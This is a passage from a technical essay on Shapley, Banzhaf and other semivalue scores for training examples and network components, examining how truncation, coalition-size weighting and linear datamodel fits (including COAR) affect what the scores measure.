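Similarly, one can expose a pair of substitute neurons by removing just those two, but finding them is difficult because a network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs. A random coalition of half the units omits both members of any given pair about a quarter of the time, so coalitions far from the full model test many possible groups at once. If the network works exactly when neuron A or neuron B is present, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the largest 1% of coalition sizes contribute less than 0.01% of that value.

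This advantage disappears if the network no longer works with half of its units missing. Inception-v3 breaks down after losing about a tenth of its filters at random, and at that level both members of a pair are absent only about 1% of the time. When more are missing, restoring one of the pair rarely has any visible effect. Random coalitions are then a slow way to find redundancy, and making them smaller doesn't help.

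Small coalitions have a stronger justification in data selection, because someone who keeps 10% of a training set will deploy a model trained on a small coalition. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* found that leave-one-out did worse than Shapley and Banzhaf values even when combined with NASH, and that scores favouring small coalitions could have an advantage when very few examples were to be kept. Scores favouring large coalitions did poorly even when most examples were to be kept. The paper attributes this to bad early choices, as NASH selects examples one at a time. This result reflects the selection method and doesn't show that small coalitions describe the full model well.

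### Dividing money

Efficiency is useful when a fixed sum must be divided among the people who supplied the data, because it makes the payments add up to that sum. Leave-one-out payments can exceed the sum, as when two records are valuable together but useless apart. They can also fall short of it, as when the only data are two identical records, since each then has a leave-one-out score of zero and nobody gets paid.

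However, one can make any positive scores add up to the right total by scaling them, though this breaks linearity. Efficiency also doesn't protect the division against manipulation. Suppose two owners hold one record each, worth 60 points alone and 80 together, so that each receives 40. One of them then submits a copy of her record under another name. If the copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for redundant features gives the original and the copy 46.7 points together and the other owner 33.3, which still add up to 80. With leave-one-out, the original and the copy would both score zero, so she would lose by copying, but two owners who happened to hold the same record would also score zero.

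The Shapley division also doesn't always give a group as much as it could produce without the others. In the three-unit game, A and C receive 5/6 together, although they can produce 1 without B. Narahari shows that this can't happen in games where a unit's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Training data are usually the opposite case, with diminishing returns. Each owner in the example above could produce 60 points alone but receives 40, and no division of 80 points could give both of them 60.

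Small coalitions are at least meaningful in such a dispute, because an owner could sell to someone who has little other data, but there is no comparable alternative for a neuron. Efficiency is also less useful for neurons, since nobody has to pay them. A user deciding which neurons to remove needs to know the effect of removing them more than a complete division of the network's accuracy among them.

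## Which coalitions truncation skips

Nobody computes the complete division for a large model. The standard algorithms average over a sample of random orders and truncate each one, skipping some marginal contributions and counting them as zero. Truncation does not reliably remove unrealistic coalitions, because the two best-known algorithms, both by Ghorbani and Zou, cut off opposite ends of the order. The one for training examples cuts off the coalitions closest to the deployed model.

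### Stopping when the model is good enough

The algorithm for training examples, which Ghorbani and Zou call Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, repeats three steps until the averages settle:

1. Put the examples in a random order and start from $v(\emptyset)$.
2. Add the next example, retrain, and credit that example with the change in test performance.
3. Once performance is within a chosen tolerance of the full model's, give every remaining example in this order a contribution of zero.

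The tolerance comes from the noise in the test score. Ghorbani and Zou resample the test set and measure how much the score of one fixed predictor varies. With 1,000 test examples and an accuracy of 95%, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so there is little reason to train more models to measure much smaller differences.

In the hypothetical learning curve from earlier, accuracy rises from 85% with a tenth of the training set to 95% with all of it. Suppose it rises with the logarithm of the training set's size, and the tolerance is one point. In a typical order, accuracy reaches 94% after 79% of the examples, and the algorithm skips the rest. It therefore skips all the near-full coalitions, and the leave-one-out score almost never enters the average.

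Truncation estimates the Shapley value well. The contributions within one order add up to the performance at the stopping point minus $v(\emptyset)$, which differs from the total that efficiency requires by less than the tolerance. Individual scores shouldn't change much either. If contributions shrink as $1/k$, where $k$ is the coalition size, the largest 21% of sizes supply only about 3% of a score when there are a thousand examples.

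Ghorbani and Zou compared truncated scores with exact ones on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples and found correlations between 0.984 and 0.995. On synthetic datasets of 100 and 1,000 examples, they also cut every order at a fixed point. Scores from the first 25% of each order had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with scores from complete orders. Skipping the largest three quarters of coalition sizes therefore changed the ranking only moderately.

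The same tests show why this truncation can't make the scores more relevant to the deployed model. If an image is harmful in small coalitions and helpful in large ones, like the barred 7, its score includes the harm but may omit the benefit. The rule can also stop the algorithm too soon when the learning curve is irregular. If accuracy comes within the tolerance, then dips and recovers, the algorithm stops before measuring the dip.

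### Stopping when the network is broken

For filters, Ghorbani and Zou start from the intact network and remove filters in a random order, crediting each with the drop in accuracy its removal causes. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they treat the network as no longer working and give the remaining filters zero for that run, so the coalitions they skip are the small ones.

The truncation threshold for Inception-v3 is 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. Either would end a run early, because the network collapses after losing about a tenth of its filters. Most runs stopped before removing 1,500 of the 17,216 filters, so nearly all the networks in the average kept at least 91% of their filters. The algorithm skipped more than 90% of the evaluations needed when removing every filter in turn.

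The choice between a 10% and a 20% stopping threshold affects the total credit, which in one run is the intact network's accuracy minus the accuracy at the stopping point. If the intact accuracy is 74%, the total is a little over 54 percentage points for a run that stops just below 20%, and a little over 64 for one that stops just below 10%.

SqueezeNet's threshold of 60% is more problematic, because a broken SqueezeNet that always gives the majority answer scores about 60%. The algorithm may then continue until some filter flips the answer, and so include the 20 points of meaningless credit that truncation should have excluded.

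Once the algorithm stops a run, it doesn't measure any recovery in accuracy that further removals would bring. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that improve performance if both are present or both absent, and harm it if only one is present. Suppose the rest of the network stays in place and the utility is 1 with both or neither and 0 with one. Removing either neuron first lowers the utility to 0, and removing the other restores it to 1. Each neuron contributes 1 in one order and −1 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0. The truncated algorithm stops after the first removal and gives each neuron a value of 1/2.

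I don't think 1/2 is the worse answer for an engineer about to remove just one of the neurons, who needs the warning. But it isn't an estimate of the Shapley value. Large recoveries are probably rare in these two image networks, because performance stayed degraded at small coalition sizes when Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in 100 complete random orders. Smaller recoveries are plausible, because removing harmful filters made SqueezeNet more accurate on the balanced set of faces.

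Both papers give saving computation as the reason for truncation. For filters, it reduced computation by close to a factor of ten. Neither paper presents truncation as a way to make coalitions more realistic, and for Inception-v3 it hardly needs to make them so. The networks it skips are nearly all useless with or without the next filter, so evaluating complete orders would probably give much the same ranking but take far more computation.

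### Which side of the threshold to check

Researchers still use the threshold rule, and a small change to it can have large effects. In *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) train one image network on a series of tasks. After each task, they freeze the filters with the highest scores so that later training can't overwrite them. They cite the same saving in computation as Ghorbani and Zou. But their printed algorithm starts with an empty network and adds filters to it, and it records a filter's contribution only if the network is already above the threshold before that filter is added.

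This misses the step at which adding a filter makes a broken network work. In the three-unit game, where C is useful only with A or B, C always joins a coalition worth 0, so the algorithm never records a contribution for it. It records only A's contribution to {B, C} and B's contribution to {A, C}, which are both 0. All three units therefore score 0, including C, which the system can't work without. Ghorbani and Zou avoid this because they check the network before removing the filter, when it still works.

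The practical harm is probably smaller, because few single filters in a large network are indispensable and the released code may differ from the printed algorithm. As printed, the algorithm also saves little time, because it has to evaluate each small network to check whether that network is above the threshold.

Vahedifar and colleagues use the scores to find a small set of filters for each task, such as a tenth of the network when there are ten tasks, that performs well when the rest are masked. If their network is as fragile as Inception-v3, though, the scores come from networks with most of their filters still active. The highest-scoring tenth may still work together, but the truncated average contains little direct evidence that it does.

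### Four rules for three units

The three-unit game shows how much depends on what exactly one leaves out.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Shapley average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Remove units in random order and stop when the utility reaches 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Count only contributions to coalitions of two | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Declare every incomplete coalition worthless | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

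The performance threshold does not change the result here. Once a coalition is worth 0, removing more units leaves it at 0, so every contribution the rule skips is 0.

The size limit changes the scores. A and B each make a nonzero contribution only when joining C alone, so their scores drop to 0. C keeps its contribution to {A, B}, which has a weight of 1/3, but loses its contributions to {A} and {B}. The scores no longer satisfy efficiency because the other two thirds of the credit came from smaller coalitions. Multiplying the scores by 3 restores the total but gives the leave-one-out scores, which make it look as if A and B could both be removed.

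Assigning zero value to incomplete coalitions preserves all four Shapley axioms, including efficiency, because it applies the ordinary Shapley formula to an altered game. In that game all three units are indispensable, so they get equal scores. These scores do not reflect the fact that {A, C} works perfectly well with only one unit missing. Diehl and Wilson's threshold for untrained models has a similar effect on data scores.

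### Limiting how many units are missing

Some studies of language models truncate by coalition size instead of performance. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) follows a rule from Held and Yang (2023), which stops sampling once fewer than half of the attention heads remain. It also stops sampling a head when the estimate is precise enough to tell whether its score is positive or negative. Because that score is truncated, a head that helps slightly when at least half of the heads remain, but does more harm when fewer remain, would count as helpful even though its Shapley value is negative.

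*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) used a much tighter limit. It scored the attention and feed-forward layers of two Llama 3 models, and the corresponding layers of Mixtral, and never removed more than four at once. The smaller Llama model has 64 such layers, so every coalition kept at least 60 of them, or about 94%. These coalitions were nearly full, though the reason for the limit was again to save computation.

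They also removed only neighbouring layers together, on the grounds that layers close to each other interact most. This leaves about 250 networks to test for the smaller Llama model, instead of $2^{64}$, but two distant layers that can replace each other are never removed together.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores overestimate the Shapley values, because they leave near-zero contributions out of the average instead of counting them as zeros. They say the scores still rank the layers accurately. That would follow if every network missing more than four layers performed at chance, since the same number of zeros would then be left out of each layer's average. But removing one typical layer had only a marginal effect, so a network without five or six typical layers may well still work. They did not compare their ranking with one from complete sampling.

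The scores identify layers that matter to the intact model. Three early layers in each model received 29% to 37% of the total credit, and removing just one of them often reduced accuracy to chance. This agreement is partly built in, because the scores include the effect of removing one layer from the complete model.

### Keeping the middle sizes

For training examples, Watson and colleagues propose dropping both ends. Their δ-Shapley value averages the marginal contributions over a band of coalition sizes:

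$$\phi_i^{\delta}=\frac{1}{B_U-B_L+1}\sum_{k=B_L}^{B_U}\Delta_i(k-1)$$

Here $k$ is the size of the coalition after example $i$ joins, and $B_L$ and $B_U$ are the limits of the band. The printed definition does not divide by the number of coalitions of each size, but the sampling procedure does. The middle band runs from $n/3$ to $2n/3$ and the low band from $0.2n$ to $0.3n$.

Watson and colleagues skip large coalitions because adding one more example to them can change little, and they skip tiny ones because models trained on so few examples are mostly noise, as the experiment with ten examples suggested. The result is a semivalue, so efficiency no longer holds. With the learning curve used above, the middle band's scores would add up to about 9 points instead of 85, so anyone using them to pay for data would have to rescale them.

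They tested the method on sets of only 100 examples because they had limited computing power. For logistic regression, the table gives computing times in seconds and rank correlations with ordinary Monte Carlo estimates of the Shapley value.

| Dataset and band | Monte Carlo time | δ-Shapley time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), middle | 1,021 | 153 | 0.87 |
| Adult (income), low | 1,021 | 215 | 0.85 |
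| Handwritten digits, middle | 817 | 139 | 0.98 |
| Handwritten digits, low | 817 | 82 | 0.90 |
| Breast cancer, middle | 586 | 263 | 0.85 |
| Breast cancer, low | 586 | 108 | 0.84 |

The largest speed-up was 9.9 times, for the digits with the low band. The convolutional network's correlations of 0.84 and 0.91 fall in the same range. When Watson and colleagues removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retrained, δ-Shapley and the Monte Carlo estimates also gave comparable results, and both did better than random scores.

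The middle band leaves out coalitions of 1 to 32 examples, which supply 78% of a Shapley value when $n=100$ if contributions shrink as $1/k$. Omitting them barely changed the ranking of the digits, with a correlation of 0.98, so examples that help medium-sized coalitions probably also help small ones in that task.

High correlations show that δ-Shapley approximates the Shapley value well, as Watson and colleagues intended, but they are not evidence that either score describes the deployed model. Even the largest coalitions in the middle band lack a third of the training set, and the correlations would be just as high if both scores missed the same changes at sizes 90 to 99.

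### Keeping only small interactions

Another way to truncate is to limit how many units may interact. The weight $c_T$ from the uniqueness proof, often called a Harsanyi dividend, measures what the units in $T$ produce together beyond what their smaller groups account for. Dropping every group of three or more leaves

$$\phi_i\approx c_{\{i\}}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}c_{\{i,j\}}$$

In the three-unit game this gives 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B and 1 to C. The total is 2 because the formula omits the correction of −1 for the full set.

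With ablation, truncation would be a very poor way to avoid unrealistic coalitions. If $v(\emptyset)=0$, the weight for a pair is $v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})$, so the formula uses only networks in which all but one or two units are ablated.

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, avoids this problem by computing the scores without ablating anything. He ran the intact models on 500 school mathematics problems and recorded where each attention head placed most of its attention. The utility of a set of heads is the joint entropy of their records, which measures how much the combined record varies between problems. A coalition of two heads is therefore two heads observed together while the whole network is running.

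This makes the coalitions realistic, but the utility no longer measures performance. A head whose attention shifts for no useful reason has high entropy and can get a high score.

The calculation also has a sign error. For pairs of heads, Bouchaffra adds the information that the two share, but his general formula subtracts it. Two heads with identical records of entropy $h$ have a joint entropy of $h$, so each should score $h/2$. With the sign reversed, each scores $3h/2$, so a head gains credit for duplicating another.

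The entropies may also reflect the number of problems more than the heads. Nearly all the pair values in BERT's first layer are about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the highest entropy that 500 records can have. This is probably because almost every problem produced a different record for every head. In that case, any two heads would seem to share all their information, regardless of what each head does.

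The omitted interactions are not small either. In GPT-2's first layer, the paper reports a value of about −5.4 for one group of three heads, compared with 5.4 to 6.2 for pairs. Each head in a layer of 12 belongs to 11 pairs and 55 groups of three. If the other groups of three have similar values, the groups of three would together add about −99 to a head's score, compared with about +32 from the pairs.

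The scores still did better than chance at choosing heads to prune. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in each layer of GPT-2 raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. When less than about 12% of the heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. Random removal was the only comparison, so the test doesn't show whether the pair terms improve on ranking heads by their individual entropies.

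## Reweighting coalition sizes and fitting near the full model

Truncation changes how much each coalition size counts, usually as a side effect of saving computation. One can also choose the weights directly by dropping the efficiency axiom and keeping the other three Shapley axioms. Game theorists call the resulting scores semivalues. They include the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, leave-one-out and δ-Shapley. The coefficients of a linear model fitted to random coalitions are also almost exactly semivalues.

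### What the other three axioms allow

A theorem from 1981, which Kwon and Zou use as the basis of their Beta Shapley method, describes every semivalue. A score is a semivalue if and only if

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}q_k\,\Delta_i(k),\qquad\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}q_k=1$$

As before, $\Delta_i(k)$ is unit $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $k$ other units. The weights $q_k$ are the same for every unit. The theorem needs a slightly stronger null-player condition, under which a unit that adds the same amount $c$ to every coalition must score $c$. The reasoning is short:

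1. By linearity, the score is a sum of the utilities $v(S)$, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient.
2. A null player must score zero whatever the other units do. The coefficients of $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and $v(S)$ must therefore cancel, which turns the score into a weighted sum of marginal contributions.
3. By symmetry, the weight of a marginal contribution depends only on the size of $S$.
4. A unit that always adds $c$ scores $c$, so the weights sum to 1.

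Without efficiency, the axioms no longer determine a single score, and the scores no longer add up to the model's performance. For the hypothetical learning curve from earlier, which rises from 10% to 95% accuracy, Shapley values would add up to 85 points, Banzhaf scores to about 9 and leave-one-out scores to about 4. Scores that give small coalitions much more weight, such as Beta(16,1) below, would add up to more than 900.

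Kwon and Zou argue that this hardly matters in machine learning, because multiplying every score by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. They also prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game are identical, so specifying the total for every game determines the weights.

### From six per cent of the units to all but one

Beta Shapley draws its weights from a beta distribution with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

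$$q_k=\binom{n-1}{k}\frac{B(k+\beta,\;n-1-k+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(a,b)=\int_0^1 t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}\,dt$. An equivalent recipe is to draw a number $t$ between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$, then keep each of the other units with probability $t$. A large $\alpha$ favours small coalitions and a large $\beta$ favours large ones. Beta(1,1) makes every $t$ equally likely and gives the Shapley value.

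The table compares the best-known scores for a game with 10,000 units.

| Score | Average number of other units present | Weight on coalitions below 10% of the units | Weight on coalitions above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 588 | 81% | about 0 |
| Beta(4,1) | 2,000 | 34% | 0.01% |
| Shapley | 5,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Banzhaf | 5,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Beta(1,4) | 8,000 | 0.01% | 34% |
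| Beta(1,16) | 9,411 | about 0 | 81% |
| Leave-one-out | 9,999 | 0 | 100% |

Shapley and Banzhaf values have the same average coalition size but very different spreads. With 10,000 training examples, Shapley values weight every coalition size equally, while nearly all the coalitions in a Banzhaf value have close to 5,000 members, with a standard deviation of about 50. Banzhaf scores therefore give almost no weight to models trained on a handful of examples, but they also give almost none to models that resemble the deployed one.

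Under Beta(16,1), coalitions contain about 6% of the units on average, and the most heavily weighted size is zero. With 200 examples, the contribution to the empty coalition gets 7.4% of the weight, compared with 0.5% in the Shapley value. Someone has to make up the utility of having no data, and that number counts about 15 times as much under Beta(16,1).

### Small coalitions win the standard tests

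Kwon and Zou's test with flipped labels covered several Beta scores. In a second test on the same 15 datasets, they trained a model on a quarter of the data, sampling examples with probability proportional to their scores and excluding any with a zero or negative score.

| Score | F1 for finding wrong labels | Accuracy after training on a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 75.7% |
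| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 75.7% |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 74.9% |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 61.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 56.4% |
| Random choice | | 72.2% |

Scores that favour large coalitions did much worse than choosing at random, probably in part because of the selection rule. Removing a single example often doesn't change accuracy at all, so many examples have a leave-one-out score of zero, and the rule excludes them all. The test also favours small coalitions by design, since the final model trains on only a quarter of the data.

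Beta(16,1) also found real labelling mistakes. On ten pairs of easily confused classes from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, it had the highest F1 of the valuation methods, though only 0.225. On the three pairs with the most errors, all tree species, it reached 0.307, against 0.273 for a method designed to find label errors.

### Banzhaf values and noisy training

Unlike Kwon and Zou's logistic regression, a neural network can produce a different model each time it trains on the same data. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) asked which semivalue best preserves its ranking when the utilities are noisy.

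They call two examples $i$ and $j$ distinguishable by $\tau$ if, at every coalition size, adding $i$ instead of $j$ gives an average utility at least $\tau$ higher. The safety margin of a score is the Euclidean length of the smallest disturbance to the list of all $2^n$ utilities that can reverse the ranking of some distinguishable pair.

The difference between two scores is a weighted sum of utility differences, one for each coalition of the remaining units. The true advantage is at least $\tau$ times the sum of the weights. The most damaging noise of a given length concentrates on the coalitions with the largest weights, and its effect is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The margin is therefore proportional to

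$$\tau\,\frac{\sum_S a_S}{\sqrt{\sum_S a_S^2}}$$

where $a_S$ is the weight on coalition $S$. This ratio is largest when all the weights are equal, which gives the Banzhaf value. With 100 examples, Shapley's margin is about 70 times that of leave-one-out, and Banzhaf's is about $5.6\times10^{14}$ times.

This huge ratio should be discounted somewhat, because its derivation assumes that someone computes all $2^{100}$ utilities and that an opponent may then place the errors wherever they do most harm. The derivation also assumes the same minimum advantage $\tau$ at every size, whereas real differences between examples usually shrink as coalitions grow.

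A more practical advantage is that every trained model helps to estimate every Banzhaf score. Wang and Jia sample random coalitions, keeping each example with probability one half, and estimate the score of $i$ as the mean utility of the coalitions with $i$ minus the mean utility of those without it. With 2,000 examples and 100,000 trained models, each estimate uses about 50,000 models trained with the example and about 50,000 trained without it. The usual Shapley method trains 2,000 models for each random order, so 100,000 models give each example only 50 marginal contributions. If training noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard errors are about $0.006\sigma$ for Banzhaf scores and $0.2\sigma$ for Shapley values. On the hypothetical learning curve, Banzhaf scores are also about a tenth as large as Shapley values, so the noise relative to the scores falls by a factor of about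 three.

Wang and Jia valued photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset five times with different random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf, so the first two rankings were practically random. Some of Banzhaf's stability may come from the better estimator rather than the weights.

The results are mixed on whether a stable ranking is also a good one. Wang and Jia trained neural networks on 13 datasets, sampling examples in proportion to their scores. Banzhaf scores gave the highest accuracy or tied for it on 11 datasets, mostly by small amounts. They also flipped a tenth of the labels and flagged the lowest-scoring tenth of examples as mislabeled. Random guessing has an F1 of about 0.10 on this test. The averages of the published results are below.

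| Datasets | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four larger ones | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Nine smaller ones | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| All 13 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Wang and Jia say that Banzhaf performed best overall, but Shapley's average is slightly higher. Banzhaf did better on the larger datasets. On the smaller ones, its performance may have been hurt by the low weight it gives to small coalitions, where wrong labels are easiest to detect.

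### The price of moving towards the full model

All these results favour coalitions with half of the examples or fewer. But someone who wants to know why the deployed model makes a particular mistake should prefer coalitions that leave out only a few examples, and the effect of one example is hard to measure in those coalitions.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, accuracy follows the hypothetical learning curve, and repeated training on the same data gives accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The table gives the number of models needed to reduce the standard error from training noise to the size of the average score. This is a modest goal, because a typical score would still be no larger than its error.

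| Coalitions | Average score, in points | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the examples | 0.00087 | 210,000 |
| 95% of the examples | 0.00046 | 4 million |
| All but one | 0.00043 | 2.1 billion |

Scores are harder to estimate with models trained on 95% of the examples than with models trained on half. The average score is about half as large, and each example is missing from only one model in 20, which leaves few models for one side of the comparison. Still, each model omits about 500 examples and so provides evidence about all of them. Leave-one-out needs about 500 times as many models because each omits only one example, although the two scores measure nearly the same thing on this curve.

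### A linear fit to random coalitions

Linear regression can separate the effects of many units removed at once. Its coefficients are semivalues.

Suppose we keep each unit independently with probability $p$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is present and 0 if not. We want the intercept $b$ and coefficients $w_i$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v(S)-b-\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2\Big]$$

1. Because the $x_i$ are independent, each coefficient depends only on its own unit: $w_i=\operatorname{Cov}(v,x_i)/\operatorname{Var}(x_i)$.
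2. The variance of $x_i$ is $p(1-p)$. The covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the mean utility with $i$ and the mean utility without it.
3. The factors cancel, so $w_i=\mathbb{E}[v(S)\mid i\in S]-\mathbb{E}[v(S)\mid i\notin S]$.
4. The presence of $i$ tells us nothing about which other units are present. Both averages therefore run over the same random coalitions of the others, and their difference is the mean marginal contribution of $i$:

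$$w_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-1-k}\,\Delta_i(k)$$

This is the $p$-weighted Banzhaf value. Setting $p=1/2$ gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, and as $p$ approaches 1 the score approaches leave-one-out. Averaging over all $p$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value. With 10,000 units and $p=0.95$, coalitions contain 9,500 units on average, with a standard deviation of about 22.

Step 3 also shows that the sample-efficient estimator works for any $p$, not only for one half, so it can be used with near-full coalitions. Wang and Jia prove that no way of sampling coalitions allows this estimator for the Shapley value, and they present it as unique to Banzhaf among the existing data scores.

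In the three-unit game, where C needs A or B, adding A raises the utility only if C is present and B is not. A and B therefore each score $p(1-p)$, and C scores $1-(1-p)^2$.

| Keep probability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9975 |
| Approaching 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At an inclusion probability of 0.95, A and B still have positive scores, unlike in leave-one-out. But the linear fit predicts that removing both lowers the utility by 0.095, when it actually falls from 1 to 0. The fit can be this wrong because only one coalition in 400 lacks both, so the large error there barely affects the average error. Anyone who uses scores fitted near the full model to plan a removal should therefore test the removal itself.

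### Datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) fitted such linear functions to the training of image classifiers. For each test image, a datamodel predicts a network's output after training on a given subset of the data. The utility is the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin changes even when the answer stays right, so it carries more information than accuracy.

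Most of the computation goes into training the models. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data. They trained another 600,000 on subsets of 75%, 750,000 on subsets of 20% and 1.5 million on subsets of 10%. A network trained on half the data took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, so the 300,000 took about 59 processor-days. The same networks can be used for every test image, so only the regression has to be repeated.

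With 50,000 coefficients per test image, plain least squares fits noise. Ilyas and colleagues therefore penalised the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to zero. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted results for new subsets less accurately than a penalised fit to 10,000 networks. The penalty also pulls the coefficients towards zero, so they are not exact Banzhaf values.

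Another small difference comes from their fixed subset size. Because the number of examples present never changes, adding a constant to every coefficient and lowering the intercept to match changes no prediction. The data therefore determine the differences between the examples' scores but not their overall level.

On new random halves, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset. This figure pools many test images, so some of the correlation must come from differences in how easy the images are. Plots for single images also showed a strong linear relationship.

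Ilyas and colleagues provide a better test of whether datamodels fitted to half-sized subsets can make accurate predictions for near-full ones. They removed between 10 and 1,280 selected training images, at most 2.6% of the set, and retrained. Predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen using the datamodels would cause a mistake, while the best competing method required removing more than 600. Models trained on half the data can therefore help identify which images matter to a model trained on nearly all of it. However, the removed images were chosen for their large expected effects or close similarity to the test image, so the result may not extend to typical examples.

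The subset size Ilyas and colleagues chose affected which images ranked highest. In one case, fits to 10% subsets found near-duplicates of the test image that fits to 50% subsets missed, and in other cases the reverse happened. They suggest that small subsets bring out the influence of large groups of similar images. Simple arithmetic supports this. If any one of $m$ similar images is enough for a correct prediction, each image matters only when the other $m-1$ are absent, so its score is $(1-p)^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the probability that an image is included in the subset.

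| Similar images | 10% kept | 50% kept | 95% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.000006 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.000002 | about 0 |

The near-zero scores on the right correctly measure what one image adds to the deployed model, but they are misleading about whether the model relies on the group.

### How to score the predictions

Researchers often judge data attribution methods by the linear datamodelling score, which applies the same idea to any list of scores. They train models on random subsets, add up the scores of the examples in each subset, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs on a test example. They then average the correlations over test examples, which avoids the pooling problem above.

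This measure depends heavily on the share of the data removed and on the number of random seeds. Even perfect scores can't predict training noise. If the output is a sum of fixed contributions $w_i$, its variance between subsets is $p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2$, which shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, while the noise from training stays about the same. If the two variances are equal at $p=0.5$, the best possible correlation is as follows.

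| Data kept | One run per subset | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.53 |

A method that scores 0.35 on 95% subsets with one run each might therefore be nearly perfect, while the same score on half-sized subsets would be mediocre. It makes little sense to compare scores from papers that used different subset sizes or numbers of runs.

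The number of subsets matters too, because with 100 of them the correlation for one test example has a standard error of about 0.1. Averaging over test examples reduces this error less than averaging independent estimates would, because all the examples use the same 100 subsets. Ilyas and colleagues note a related problem in their own fits, where the errors in the coefficients are correlated because test images share networks.

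The score also tests only random removals of one size. In the three-unit game at $p=0.95$, a method's score would barely drop if it failed to capture that A and B are substitutes. Additive predictions lose more accuracy where interactions are common, as in the fine-tuning experiment by Heidari and colleagues.

### The same fit for neurons

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, applied this regression to the parts of a trained network. Their method, COAR, ablates a random subset of the units by setting their weights to zero and records the margin on an input. After many thousands of repetitions, it fits one coefficient per unit. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual margins on new ablations of the same size, averaged over inputs.

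| Network | Units | Share ablated | Ablated networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 on short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 on yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

Zhang and colleagues list COAR as a linear approximation, separate from the game-theoretic methods, and their table has no component-level counterpart to Data Banzhaf. The regression link suggests that COAR is such a counterpart. Its coefficients for ResNet-50 are Banzhaf values with a keep probability of 0.95, up to a common shift and sampling error.

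Leave-one-out scores for ResNet-50 had a correlation of only 0.34 on the same test. Ablating 5% of the filters removes 1,136 at once, and a filter's effect in such a network can evidently differ a good deal from its effect in the intact one. Training noise can't explain the low correlation, because the network isn't retrained and the same ablation always gives the same margin. COAR's correlation of 0.65 means that it explains only about 42% of the variance. The rest comes from interactions and from estimating 22,720 coefficients with limited data.

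Without training noise, effects can be easier to predict closer to the intact network. Shah and colleagues fitted coefficients for GPT-2 with 2.5% of its units ablated. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 when they ablated 5% of the units and 0.89 when they ablated 1%. Training data shows the opposite pattern, because effects near the full set are hard to distinguish from noise. For ResNet-50, fits made at 5% predicted small ablations better than fits made at 10%, while fits made at 10% were better for large ablations.

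A network with five per cent of its components ablated is still not obviously close to the deployed one. Inception-v3 collapses at about ten per cent, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation pushes activations outside their normal range. COAR predicts the effect of that disturbance, including any harm caused by the zeros.

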